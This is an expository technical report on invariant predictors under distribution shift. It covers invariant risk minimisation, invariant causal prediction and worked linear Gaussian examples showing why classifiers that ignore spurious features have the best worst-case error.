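# Optimal invariant predictors under distribution shift in linear Gaussian models

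## What problem is an invariant predictor meant to solve?

An invariant predictor uses only those features of its input whose relation to the target (the category or number to be predicted) stays the same across conditions. Most machine learning methods assume that future data will follow the same probability distribution as the training data. This assumption often fails, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a survey moves to another country. Invariant predictors are meant to address this problem, known as distribution shift, in which the joint distribution of inputs and targets differs between training and use.

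Distribution shift takes several forms. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, and a given input still goes with the same labels. Sometimes certain labels become more common. In harder cases, the link between input and label changes, so a pattern from the training data no longer holds. Work on invariant prediction deals with cases where some features keep their link to the label, others do not, and it is not known in advance which are which.

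*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network achieves a low training error by relying on the landscape, and then fails on cows on a beach. But if the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of cows are on pasture in one and 90% in the other, we can tell from the data that the link between grass and cows varies.

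Each country here is an environment, meaning one of the conditions under which somebody collected data, with its own joint distribution of inputs and label. A laboratory, a year or a measuring device can also be an environment. Standard practice discards the information about which environment each example came from. For example, the NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, a benchmark derived from NIST, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, this shuffling discards evidence about what is stable across writers.

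The risk of a predictor f in environment e, written R^e(f), is its expected loss there, such as the mean squared error or the proportion of wrong answers. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default way to train most predictors, pools the data from all training environments and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss. This is hard to improve on if later data resemble the pooled data. The invariance literature instead aims to minimise the worst-case risk, which is the largest R^e(f) over every environment that could arise, including ones absent from the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues interpret "every environment" broadly enough to include a world in which the Sun has been switched off.

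### A regression with one cause and one effect

Three variables are enough to show ERM going wrong. In the example that Arjovsky and colleagues use, the task is to predict Y from X1 and X2, where:

- X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s;
- Y is X1 plus independent Gaussian noise, also of variance s;
- X2 is Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1.

A list like this is a structural equation model. It has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes (its "parents") and its own noise. X1 is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of X2. Changing one equation and leaving the rest alone is called an intervention. The equations hold more information than the joint distribution because they also determine the effect of each intervention. For example, replacing the last equation with "X2 is 0" removes X2's dependence on Y but doesn't change how Y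 depends on X1. Each intervention produces a new distribution, and so a new environment.

Least squares offers three regressions worth comparing.

| Predict Y from | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | At s = 10 | At s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | none | s/(s + 1/2) | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/(s + 1) | s/(s + 1) | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

To derive the last row, let N be the noise in Y and M the noise in X2. Once X1 is known, predicting Y only requires estimating N, and X2 − X1 = N + M is a noisy measurement of N. The best estimate multiplies this measurement by s/(s + 1), the share of its variance that comes from N. The prediction is therefore X1 + (X2 − X1) · s/(s + 1).

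Only the regression on X1 keeps its coefficient whatever s is. (So does a regression on nothing at all, which predicts 0 everywhere. Invariance on its own is cheap.)

Suppose we train on two environments of equal size, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20. Every variance and covariance in the model is a linear function of s, so the pooled data have exactly the moments of a single environment with s = 15. ERM therefore puts weight 1/16 on X1, the cause of Y, and 15/16 on X2, its effect. This rule is much better on the training data than the invariant rule, which predicts Y by X1, with a mean squared error of 15/16 compared with 15.

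Now suppose a disturbance changes the variance of the noise in X2 to v. The pooled rule's error is N/16 − 15M/16, so its mean squared error is (s + 225v)/256, while the invariant rule's is s whatever the value of v. At s = 10, the pooled rule remains more accurate until v reaches about 11.3, after which its error keeps growing without limit as v increases. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest replacing the equation for X2 with the constant 1,000,000, in which case the pooled rule predicts values near 940,000 for a Y whose standard deviation, at s = 10, is under 5. The pooled rule can also fail when the equation for X2 is unchanged. If s is 0.1 and everything else is as it was originally, its mean squared error is 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the invariant rule.

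The full set of environments in this example allows any change to the equations for X1 and X2, but only changes within a finite range to the noise in Y. The only linear predictor of Y with finite worst-case risk over this set puts weight 1 on X1 and weight 0 on X2. With any other weight on X1 or X2, interventions on that variable can make the error arbitrarily large.

Minimising the worst risk among the training environments, instead of the average, does not fix ERM here. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Any weighting of s = 10 and s = 20 is equivalent to a single value of s between them, so the weight on X2 stays between 10/11 and 20/21. Minimising the worst training risk therefore protects against mixtures of the training environments, which is much weaker than protection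 against new environments.

### Invariant causal prediction

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, cites a 1954 argument by the statistician John Tukey that regression coefficients get their theoretical significance from being stable. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a procedure based on stability that has statistical guarantees, called invariant causal prediction.

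The central assumption is that some subset of the p input variables predicts Y linearly with the same coefficients in every environment. The noise must also have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the variables in the subset. The distribution of the inputs may otherwise change arbitrarily. If a linear structural equation model generated the data, the direct causes of Y form such a subset, provided that no intervention changed the equation for Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The analyst does not need to know which variables the interventions affected.

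The method goes through all 2^p subsets of the p inputs, starting with the empty set. For each subset, it tests whether the regression of Y on those variables has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments. Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. In one, the analyst fits the regression on all environments except one and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The faster version fits a single pooled regression and compares the mean and variance of its residuals across environments. The method then returns the intersection of all the subsets that pass. This choice is cautious. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the true subset passes with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection contains only variables from the true subset.

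A variant of the three-variable model shows the search at work. Let the variance of X1 be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, but hold the noise in Y at 10 and the noise in X2 at 1. With plenty of data:

- the empty set fails, because the variance of Y rises from 20 to 30;
- X2 alone fails, because its coefficient moves from 20/21 to 30/31;
- X1 alone passes, with coefficient 1 and residual variance 10 in both environments;
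- X1 and X2 together also pass, with weights 1/11 and 10/11 in both, since neither noise term has changed.

The intersection of the two sets that passed is X1, the one direct cause. With a single environment, the empty set would also have passed, and the method would have identified no direct causes. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear Gaussian models the method finds all the direct causes under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that each variable other than Y is the sole target of an intervention in some environment, and that the intervention moves the variable away from its usual mean.

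On the original example, the method rejects every candidate set of variables. With s = 10 and s = 20, the regression on X1 has residual variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects the right answer along with the three wrong ones. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement, so that the best prediction has to match across environments but the spread around it may vary. Their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. They also object that the search grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that it assumes the observed variables are the causally meaningful ones, which is hard to justify for pixels. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*,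 proved that just deciding whether a non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments, so no fast general algorithm exists unless P = NP.

### "Invariant", "causal" and "spurious"

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call a subset of variables invariant if the conditional distribution of Y given those variables is the same in every environment. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set as long as nobody intervenes on Y. An invariant set can also contain an effect of Y if nobody intervenes on that effect. For example, one of the subsets that passed the test above contains X2, which is an effect of Y.

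Leaving out such an effect can greatly increase prediction error. In the variant just described, the mean squared error is 10 with X1 alone and 10/11 with both X1 and X2. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) calls the set that keeps the usable effects the "stable blanket". It proves that this set contains every variable that adds information about Y when there are no interventions, and shrinks to the direct causes when there are interventions on every variable except Y. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for any fixed intervention, a predictor based on the stable blanket does at least as well as one based on the direct causes. This is compatible with the statement by Arjovsky and colleagues that an invariant predictor uses only the direct causes of Y, because their set of environments includes interventions on every variable except Y.

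Invariant features can even all be effects of the label rather than its causes. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) use a model in which the label causes all the features, which are Gaussian with means that depend on the label. Some of these features are invariant because their mean given the label and their variance are the same in every environment. The data could not settle the direction of causation, because the log-odds of the label given the invariant features are linear in those features, as they would be if the features caused the label through a logistic regression.

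"Spurious" has the least settled meaning of the three words. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to coincidence or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers tended to call a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was one a human would not use, or caused harm. A correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense can also be stable. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is non-causal but steady enough to use for prediction.

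The case that matters for the Gaussian model is the reverse one, in which the label causes a feature. Their correlation is then causal, so it is not spurious in the statistical sense, no matter how much its strength varies between environments. For this reason, Rosenfeld and colleagues call such features "environmental" instead. This report follows most of the literature in keeping the word "spurious", but uses it only for a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments, regardless of the direction of causation.

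### Why linear Gaussian models

Linear Gaussian models make the many failures of invariant methods easier to diagnose, even though real data such as photographs of cows do not fit them. When a method does badly on images, it is hard to tell whether the optimiser stopped at a poor solution, there were too few data, or the objective itself has its minimum in the wrong place. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, note that invariant methods "sometimes help and sometimes do not", and they also use a linear Gaussian model to investigate why. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of IRM, concedes that the evidence for it over ERM "was limited".

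Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, reduced the problem to six small linear tasks, by default with five invariant features, five spurious ones and three environments of 10,000 examples each. At test time they shuffled the spurious features across examples, so that only a predictor that ignores them could do well. None of the three invariance methods they tried passed every task. The practical form of IRM did far better than ERM on a larger version of the regression above. In the least noisy environment its error was 0.20, compared with 1.62 for ERM and an attainable error of 0.05. On a linear version of the cows and camels problem, it got 42% to 50% of the answers wrong, slightly more than ERM did. These results come from finite samples and a fixed number of gradient steps, so they don't show whether the objective or the search for its minimum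 was at fault.

The best predictor in a linear Gaussian model has a formula, as in the table of regressions above, so one can skip the training run. With unlimited data from each environment, one can often work out on paper which predictors minimise a method's objective and compare them with the predictor one wanted. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume infinite samples to "isolate the behavior of the objectives themselves". If the exact minimiser still puts weight on spurious features, a better optimiser would only find that minimiser more reliably, and more data from the same environments would not change it.

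## What does the best classifier look like in the linear Gaussian model?

In the classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the best classifier depends only on a few means and variances, so one can write it down without training anything. The model generates each example in four steps:

- The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The value of η is the same in every environment.
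- The invariant features z_c are Gaussian with mean yμ_c and covariance σ_c²I, where I is the identity matrix. Each of the d_c features therefore has variance σ_c² and its own independent noise. Neither μ_c nor σ_c depends on the environment.
- The d_e spurious features z_e are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and covariance σ_e²I, and both μ_e and σ_e depend on the environment e. Given the label, z_e is independent of z_c.
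- The learner does not observe the features themselves, only an input x = f(z_c, z_e). In the linear case x = Az_c + Bz_e, with matrices A and B that are the same everywhere.

The function f has to be injective, so that two different sets of feature values never produce the same input. Otherwise no method could recover z_c from x, even with unlimited data. The model does not restrict how μ_e and σ_e vary across environments. A spurious feature can have a large mean in one environment, zero mean in another (where it is useless for prediction) and a mean of the opposite sign in a third. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more spurious features than invariant ones, and fewer environments than features of either kind.

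The running example has one invariant feature, two spurious features and balanced classes (η = 1/2). The table gives the means for y = +1, which change sign for y = −1.

| | Mean of z_c | Variance of z_c | Mean of z_e | Variance of each spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Environment 2 | 1 | 1 | (0, 3) | 2 |

Each environment has one informative spurious feature, but not the same one.

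### The log-odds of the label

To make as few errors as possible in a given environment, a classifier should predict whichever label is more probable given the features. The log-odds, log[P(y = +1 | z) / P(y = −1 | z)], are positive exactly when +1 is more probable. By Bayes' rule they equal

log[η/(1 − η)] + log p(z | y = +1) − log p(z | y = −1).

Take a single feature z with class means m and −m and variance s². Apart from a constant that both classes share, its log-density is −(z − m)²/2s² in class +1 and −(z + m)²/2s² in class −1. The difference is

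[(z + m)² − (z − m)²] / 2s² = 4mz / 2s² = 2mz/s².

The z² terms cancel because the variance is the same in both classes. If the variances differed, a quadratic term would remain and the best classifier would not be linear.

When several features are independent given the label, their joint density is the product of the separate densities, so the logarithms add up:

log-odds = (2μ_c/σ_c²)·z_c + (2μ_e/σ_e²)·z_e + log[η/(1 − η)].

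This is the Bayes classifier of environment e, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c² on the invariant features, 2μ_e/σ_e² on the spurious ones, and a bias that depends only on how common the two classes are. In the running example, the bias is zero and the weights are (2; 4, 0) in environment 1 and (2; 0, 3) in environment 2, where the number before the semicolon is the weight on z_c. When all the variances are 1, the weights are proportional to the means, as in the model with one core and one spurious feature that *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses.

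The same algebra works for any covariance matrix Σ that the two classes share. Half the difference between (z + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z + μ) and (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹z, so the general weight vector is 2Σ⁻¹μ. *Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) traces weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the class means are opposites only to simplify the calculations. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the classifier for arbitrary means μ₁ and μ₂, which has weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) and measures z from the midpoint between the means. When the means are μ and −μ, the midpoint is zero and the difference is 2μ, so the weights are again 2Σ⁻¹μ.

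Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the formula for the output of any linear featurizer, including one that combines features. For example, suppose a featurizer returns only the sum of z_c and the first spurious feature. In environment 1, this sum has mean 3 and variance 2, so its best weight is 2 · 3/2 = 3. In environment 2, it has mean 1 and variance 3, so its best weight is 2 · 1/3 = 2/3.

Even when all the features are available, the best prediction for a single input can depend on the environment. Suppose z_c = −0.5 and z_e = (2, 1). The Bayes classifier for environment 1 gives log-odds of −1 + 8 = 7, or a 99.9% probability of the label +1. The Bayes classifier for environment 2 gives −1 + 3 = 2, or 88%. Using z_c alone gives log-odds of −1, or 27%. All three probabilities are correct given the assumed environment and the features used.

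### How often a linear classifier errs

A linear score w·z + b is itself Gaussian given the label. Write m for w·μ and s for the standard deviation of the score, √(wᵀΣw). The score then has mean b + m in class +1 and b − m in class −1. An error in class +1 is a score below zero, and an error in class −1 is a score above zero. If F(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the overall error is

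η F(−(m + b)/s) + (1 − η) F(−(m − b)/s).

With balanced classes and b = 0, this reduces to F(−m/s). Here m/s is the signal-to-noise ratio of the score, which doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m/s cannot exceed √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). The Bayes weights reach this limit: with w = 2Σ⁻¹μ, m is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹μ and s is 2√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). For independent features, the square of the best possible ratio is

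‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + ‖μ_e‖²/σ_e²,

so the contributions of the invariant and the spurious features simply add. In environment 1 of the running example they are 1 and 4, and in environment 2 they are 1 and 9/2.

| Predictor | Weights on (z_c; z_e) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, in environment 1 | (2; 4, 0) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 1.27% |
| Bayes classifier, in environment 2 | (2; 0, 3) | √5.5 ≈ 2.35 | 0.95% |
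| z_c only, in either environment | (2; 0, 0) | 1 | 15.9% |

A feature's weight is a poor measure of how informative the feature is. The useful spurious feature has a weight of 4 in environment 1 and 3 in environment 2, but it separates the classes better in environment 2. A weight is a mean divided by a variance, so unlike the signal-to-noise ratio, it depends on the feature's units.

Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023) use a different convention in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*, where they give the optimal error as F(−Δ/2) and call Δ the signal-noise ratio. Their Δ measures the distance between the two class means, while m measures the distance from one mean to the threshold, so Δ = 2m/s.

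The bias matters when the classes are unbalanced. If r is the signal-to-noise ratio of the Bayes classifier and β₀ = log[η/(1 − η)] is its bias, the general formula becomes

η F(−r − β₀/2r) + (1 − η) F(−r + β₀/2r).

Suppose 90% of the labels are +1 and the classifier uses only z_c from the running example, so that r = 1 and β₀ is about 2.2. Its error is 7.0%, compared with 15.9% without the bias β₀ and 10% for a rule that always predicts +1. But it misclassifies 54% of the rare class, which is worse than a coin toss, because it minimises overall error and the rare class is small.

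### The optimal invariant predictor

Rosenfeld and colleagues define the optimal invariant predictor as a featurizer that returns exactly z_c, followed by a classifier with weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and bias log[η/(1 − η)]. Its score is the log-odds of the label given z_c alone, so it is what the Bayes classifier would be if the spurious features did not exist. In the running example its score is 2z_c, and it errs 15.9% of the time in both environments, because the joint distribution of z_c and the label is the same in both. Within either training environment, ignoring the spurious features therefore lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and any benefit has to come from environments outside the training set.

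The definition requires the featurizer to recover all the invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues did not require this, and it would be hard to say what "all" means without a model of the data. Under their definition, a featurizer that returns nothing also yields an invariant predictor, as the regression on no variables did earlier. A featurizer that returns only some of the invariant features does too, but it discards useful information. With two invariant features, each with mean 1 and variance 1, a classifier that uses one errs 15.9% of the time, and a classifier that uses both errs 7.9% of the time.

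A predictor that uses only z_c is also unaffected by a background typical of one class when the input has no relevant content. Consider an input with z_c = 0 and z_e = (2, 0). The optimal invariant predictor gives the label +1 a probability of 50%, while the Bayes classifier of environment 1 gives it 99.97% (log-odds of 8). Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found something similar in an image classifier. They trained a standard network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in data where the birds usually appeared against a matching background, then tested it on scenes that belonged to neither class. On average, the network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

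The optimal invariant predictor is unique, but it can be split into a featurizer and a classifier in many ways. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that multiplying the featurizer's output by any invertible matrix U, and undoing this in the classifier, leaves the predictor unchanged, since (wᵀU⁻¹)(UΦ) = wᵀΦ. For example, a featurizer that returns 10z_c with a weight of 0.2 gives the same predictor as one that returns z_c with a weight of 2. We can therefore judge a training method only by whether its featurizer and weights together give the right score for each x.

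Whether the best classifier is unique depends on the loss. Logistic loss penalises wrong probabilities, and only one score gives the correct probability for every value of z_c. The error rate depends only on the sign of the score, so 2z_c and 7z_c have the same error rate in the running example.

It is also tempting to identify an invariant predictor by looking for zeros among its weights. But the zeros are on the spurious features, and the learner sees only mixtures. Suppose the three observed inputs are

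- x₁ = z_c + z₁,
- x₂ = z₁ + z₂,
- x₃ = z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two spurious features. Solving for the invariant feature gives z_c = x₁ − x₂ + x₃, so the optimal invariant predictor is 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃. It puts as much weight on x₂ and x₃, which contain nothing but spurious features, as on x₁, because it needs them to subtract z₁ from x₁. Dropping x₂ and x₃ would leave a classifier that depends on z₁. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a related example, in which the best rule puts full weight on a nuisance variable and has an output that is statistically independent of it. Such cases, it argues, call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

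Mixing does not change any error rates, because an invertible linear map leaves μᵀΣ⁻¹μ unchanged. The only difficulty is that the learner does not know the map and has to find the direction of z_c by comparing environments.

### Reading the model with the causes reversed

The data are consistent with either the label causing z_c or z_c causing the label. To generate the running example with z_c first, we draw z_c from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means 1 and −1, each with variance 1. We then set the label to +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2z_c)), which is 88% when z_c = 1, and draw the spurious features given the label as before. The joint distribution is the same, but z_c is now a cause of the label, as in most accounts of invariant causal prediction.

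The two readings suggest different changes between environments. If the label causes z_c, as a disease causes symptoms, the disease might become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The weights 2μ_c/σ_c² would then remain correct, but the bias would not. If z_c causes the label, the distribution of z_c might change in the population, and both the weights and the bias would remain correct. The model holds η, μ_c and σ_c fixed across environments, so neither change can occur.

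### When the noise is correlated

The weight on z_c is 2 in every row of the table of predictors above, whether or not the classifier also uses the spurious features. This follows from the assumption that z_c and z_e are independent given the label. Their joint density given the label then factors, so the log-odds are a sum of two terms, one that depends only on z_c and one that depends only on z_e. Deleting the spurious weights from a Bayes classifier therefore leaves exactly the optimal invariant predictor.

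The split does not require Gaussian distributions or equal variances. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that for any binary label and any two groups of features that are independent given the label, the log-odds given both groups equal the sum of the log-odds given each group, minus the log-odds of the label without any features. The subtraction prevents the class proportions, which are included in each group's log-odds, from being counted twice. Features within a group may be correlated. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) uses a Gaussian model of this kind, with a general covariance matrix for each group and zero covariance between the groups. The weights on z_c are then 2Σ_c⁻¹μ_c, where Σ_c is the covariance of the invariant features, and including z_e still does not change them.

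When the groups are correlated, the best classifier can use a feature that is useless on its own. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses the simplest case. The first feature is the label plus noise and the second is pure noise, independent of the label, but the two noises have correlation c. If the noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −cs₁/s₂. The second feature, which statisticians call a suppressor, gets a non-zero weight whenever c is not zero, because it carries information about the noise in the first. With unit variances and c = 0.6, the weights are 3.125 and −1.875, and the error falls from 15.9% to 10.6%. If the second feature is an exact copy of the noise in the first, subtracting it from the first recovers the label without error.

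Now let the second feature be informative as well. Suppose z_c has mean 1, a single spurious feature z_e has mean 2, both have variance 1, and their noises have correlation c. Then Σ⁻¹ is the matrix with rows (1, −c) and (−c, 1), divided by 1 − c², and the weights 2Σ⁻¹μ are

2(1 − 2c)/(1 − c²) on z_c and 2(2 − c)/(1 − c²) on z_e.

| Correlation c | Weight on z_c | Weight on z_e | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
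| −0.5 | 5.33 | 6.67 | 0.11% |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.27% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2.28% |
| 0.8 | −3.33 | 6.67 | 1.27% |

The joint distribution of z_c and the label is the same in all four rows, so a classifier that uses only z_c should give it a weight of 2 in each. But in a classifier that uses both z_c and z_e, the weight on z_c can be larger than 2, zero or negative. Given the label y and z_e, the expected value of z_c is (1 − 2c)y + cz_e. At c = 0.5 the label drops out, so z_c adds no information about the label once z_e is known. At c = 0.8 the coefficient of y is negative, so among examples with the same z_e, those with a higher z_c are more likely to have the label −1.

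Deleting the spurious weight no longer gives the optimal invariant predictor in these cases. At c = 0.5 it leaves no classifier, and at c = 0.8 it leaves one with the wrong sign, which errs 84.1% of the time. Getting the right weight requires refitting the classifier on z_c alone. An alternative is whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated before the classifier is fitted. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tried several whitening methods on the suppressor example and found that only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence from the Bayes classifier.

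Correlated noise also makes the distinction between invariant and spurious features less clear. A suppressor is unrelated to the label in every environment. If its correlation with z_c is also the same in every environment, the two features are jointly invariant, and the best invariant predictor should use both. If the correlation varies, the best joint classifier's weights on both features vary with it, even though each feature's own relation to the label stays the same.

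## Why does the best classifier under shift ignore spurious features?

If the spurious means can take any value, no classifier has a lower worst-case error than the optimal invariant predictor. The reason to use this predictor is that the link between the spurious features and the label can disappear or reverse in some environments. For linear classifiers, the result follows from the Gaussian model's error formula alone.

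### The error as a function of the spurious mean

Take a linear score w_c·z_c + w_e·z_e + b. In an environment with spurious mean μ_e and variance σ_e², its signal and its standard deviation given the label are

m = w_c·μ_c + w_e·μ_e and s = √(σ_c²‖w_c‖² + σ_e²‖w_e‖²),

and its error is, as before, η F(−(m + b)/s) + (1 − η) F(−(m − b)/s). The spurious mean affects the error only through m.

Suppose first that w_e is not zero. Consider an environment whose spurious mean has length t and points opposite to w_e, so that μ_e = −t·w_e/‖w_e‖. Then m = w_c·μ_c − t‖w_e‖, while s does not depend on t. As t grows, m falls without limit, both normal probabilities approach 1, and so does the error. Shrinking w_e doesn't prevent this, because a large enough t still pushes the error toward 1.

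The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·score)), is always larger than −y·score. Since y·score has mean m + (2η − 1)b, the expected loss in this environment is more than

t‖w_e‖ − w_c·μ_c − (2η − 1)b,

which grows without limit as t does.

If w_e is zero, μ_e and σ_e drop out of the formula, so the error is the same in every environment. The best such classifier is then the one that best predicts the label from z_c, which has weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and bias log[η/(1 − η)]. Its worst-case error in the running example is 15.9%, while the error of any linear classifier with a non-zero w_e can be made as close to 100% as we like by choosing the environment. This proves the claim for linear classifiers.

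The error is constant only because the model fixes the joint distribution of z_c and the label. *GRIT* (2025) treats the case where the distribution of the stable features can also shift. It bounds the risk after a shift by three terms: the training risk, the effect of changes in the stable features, and the direct effect of changes in the unstable ones. Giving the unstable features no weight removes the third term but not the second. The bound on the third term depends on the size of the shift and the length of the weight vector in the unstable directions. The Gaussian model has the same structure, since moving the spurious mean by δ changes m by w_e·δ, which is at most ‖w_e‖‖δ‖ in absolute value.

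### Reversal in the running example

The table gives error rates for four classifiers. In a "reversed" environment, the spurious mean has the opposite sign and the variances are unchanged. The pooled classifier is the least-squares fit to equal amounts of data from environments 1 and 2, and its weights are in the proportion (1; 0.84, 0.74).

| Classifier | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 1 reversed | Environment 2 reversed |
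|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier of environment 1 | 1.3% | 36.9% | 91.0% | 36.9% |
| Bayes classifier of environment 2 | 29.0% | 0.95% | 29.0% | 93.2% |
| Pooled least squares | 3.7% | 4.3% | 67.6% | 74.1% |
| Optimal invariant predictor | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The Bayes classifier of environment 1 already does badly in environment 2, where nothing has reversed. The first spurious feature has mean zero there, so it is noise with variance 2, but the classifier gives it a weight of 4. The signal m is 2 and the standard deviation is 6. When environment 1 is reversed, m is 2 − 8 = −6 and the standard deviation is √20, so the classifier is wrong 91% of the time. It is also confident when it is wrong, and its expected logistic loss is above 6, compared with about 0.36 for the optimal invariant predictor and 0.69 for a classifier that always gives each label a probability of 50%.

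For any Bayes classifier with balanced classes, let r_c = ‖μ_c‖/σ_c and r_e = ‖μ_e‖/σ_e be the signal-to-noise ratios of the two groups of features. Reversing the spurious mean changes the classifier's ratio from √(r_c² + r_e²) to

(r_c² − r_e²)/√(r_c² + r_e²).

So the classifier does worse than random guessing whenever the spurious features were more informative than the invariant ones, and its accuracy falls further the more informative they were.

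The spurious features are just as informative after the reversal as before. In reversed environment 1, a classifier with weights (2; −4, 0) errs only 1.3% of the time. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* proves that, with one core and one spurious feature, when the spurious feature changes sign, its best weight also changes sign and the lowest attainable error stays the same. But a classifier trained beforehand has to use one sign for that weight, whether or not the feature reverses.

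Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated a reversal of the spurious correlations, using three invariant and six spurious features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones in environments like those in training. ERM did well in new environments from the same distribution, but failed badly when the researchers negated the means of the spurious features.

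Arjovsky and colleagues built the same kind of reversal into Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly is right 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of the examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A rule that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

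### Small shifts are enough

The proof above uses spurious means of unlimited length, which may seem unrealistic. But suppose the possible means form a ball of radius ρ around zero, with balanced classes, b = 0 and a fixed variance σ_e². The worst mean for a given classifier again points against w_e, and has length ρ. The worst-case signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

(w_c·μ_c − ρ‖w_e‖)/√(σ_c²‖w_c‖² + σ_e²‖w_e‖²).

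If the numerator is positive, setting w_e to zero shrinks the denominator without shrinking the numerator, so the ratio rises. If the numerator is zero or negative, the classifier errs at least half the time in the worst case, and using z_c alone is better. In both cases, the best w_e is zero, whatever the radius.

For example, suppose z_c is as in the running example and there is one spurious feature, with variance 1 and a mean between −0.5 and 0.5. A classifier with weight 1 on z_c and 0.2 on the spurious feature has an error between 14.0% and 18.9%, depending on the mean. Ignoring the spurious feature gives an error of 15.9%, so using it can raise the error by more than it can lower it.

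A shorter proof, which also covers unbalanced classes and non-linear classifiers, uses the centre of the ball, where the spurious mean is zero. There, z_e has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of z_c, so it gives no information about the class, and no classifier can do better than the best one based on z_c. That classifier is the optimal invariant predictor, and its error is the same across the ball. Any classifier's worst-case error is at least its error at the centre, so none can have a lower worst-case error than the optimal invariant predictor.

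Even zero need not be among the possible means. Suppose there are only two, μ and −μ, with the same variance. In an equal mixture of the two environments, half the examples of each class have spurious features centred on μ and half have them centred on −μ. The spurious features are then independent of the label, so no classifier's average error over the two environments is below that of the optimal invariant predictor. The larger of its two errors cannot be below it either. (If all the possible means lie on one side of zero, it can be better to keep some weight on the spurious features.)

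### Worst case and average case

In a worst-case comparison, the environment is chosen in response to the classifier, as if by an opponent. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, an insurer estimates the probability of a claim from a car's safety features and its colour. Customers who can query the formula may respond by choosing a different colour to get a lower premium, which changes the prediction without changing their chance of making a claim. Because they want a low premium rather than a large error for the insurer, the worst-case risk is only an upper bound on the insurer's actual risk.

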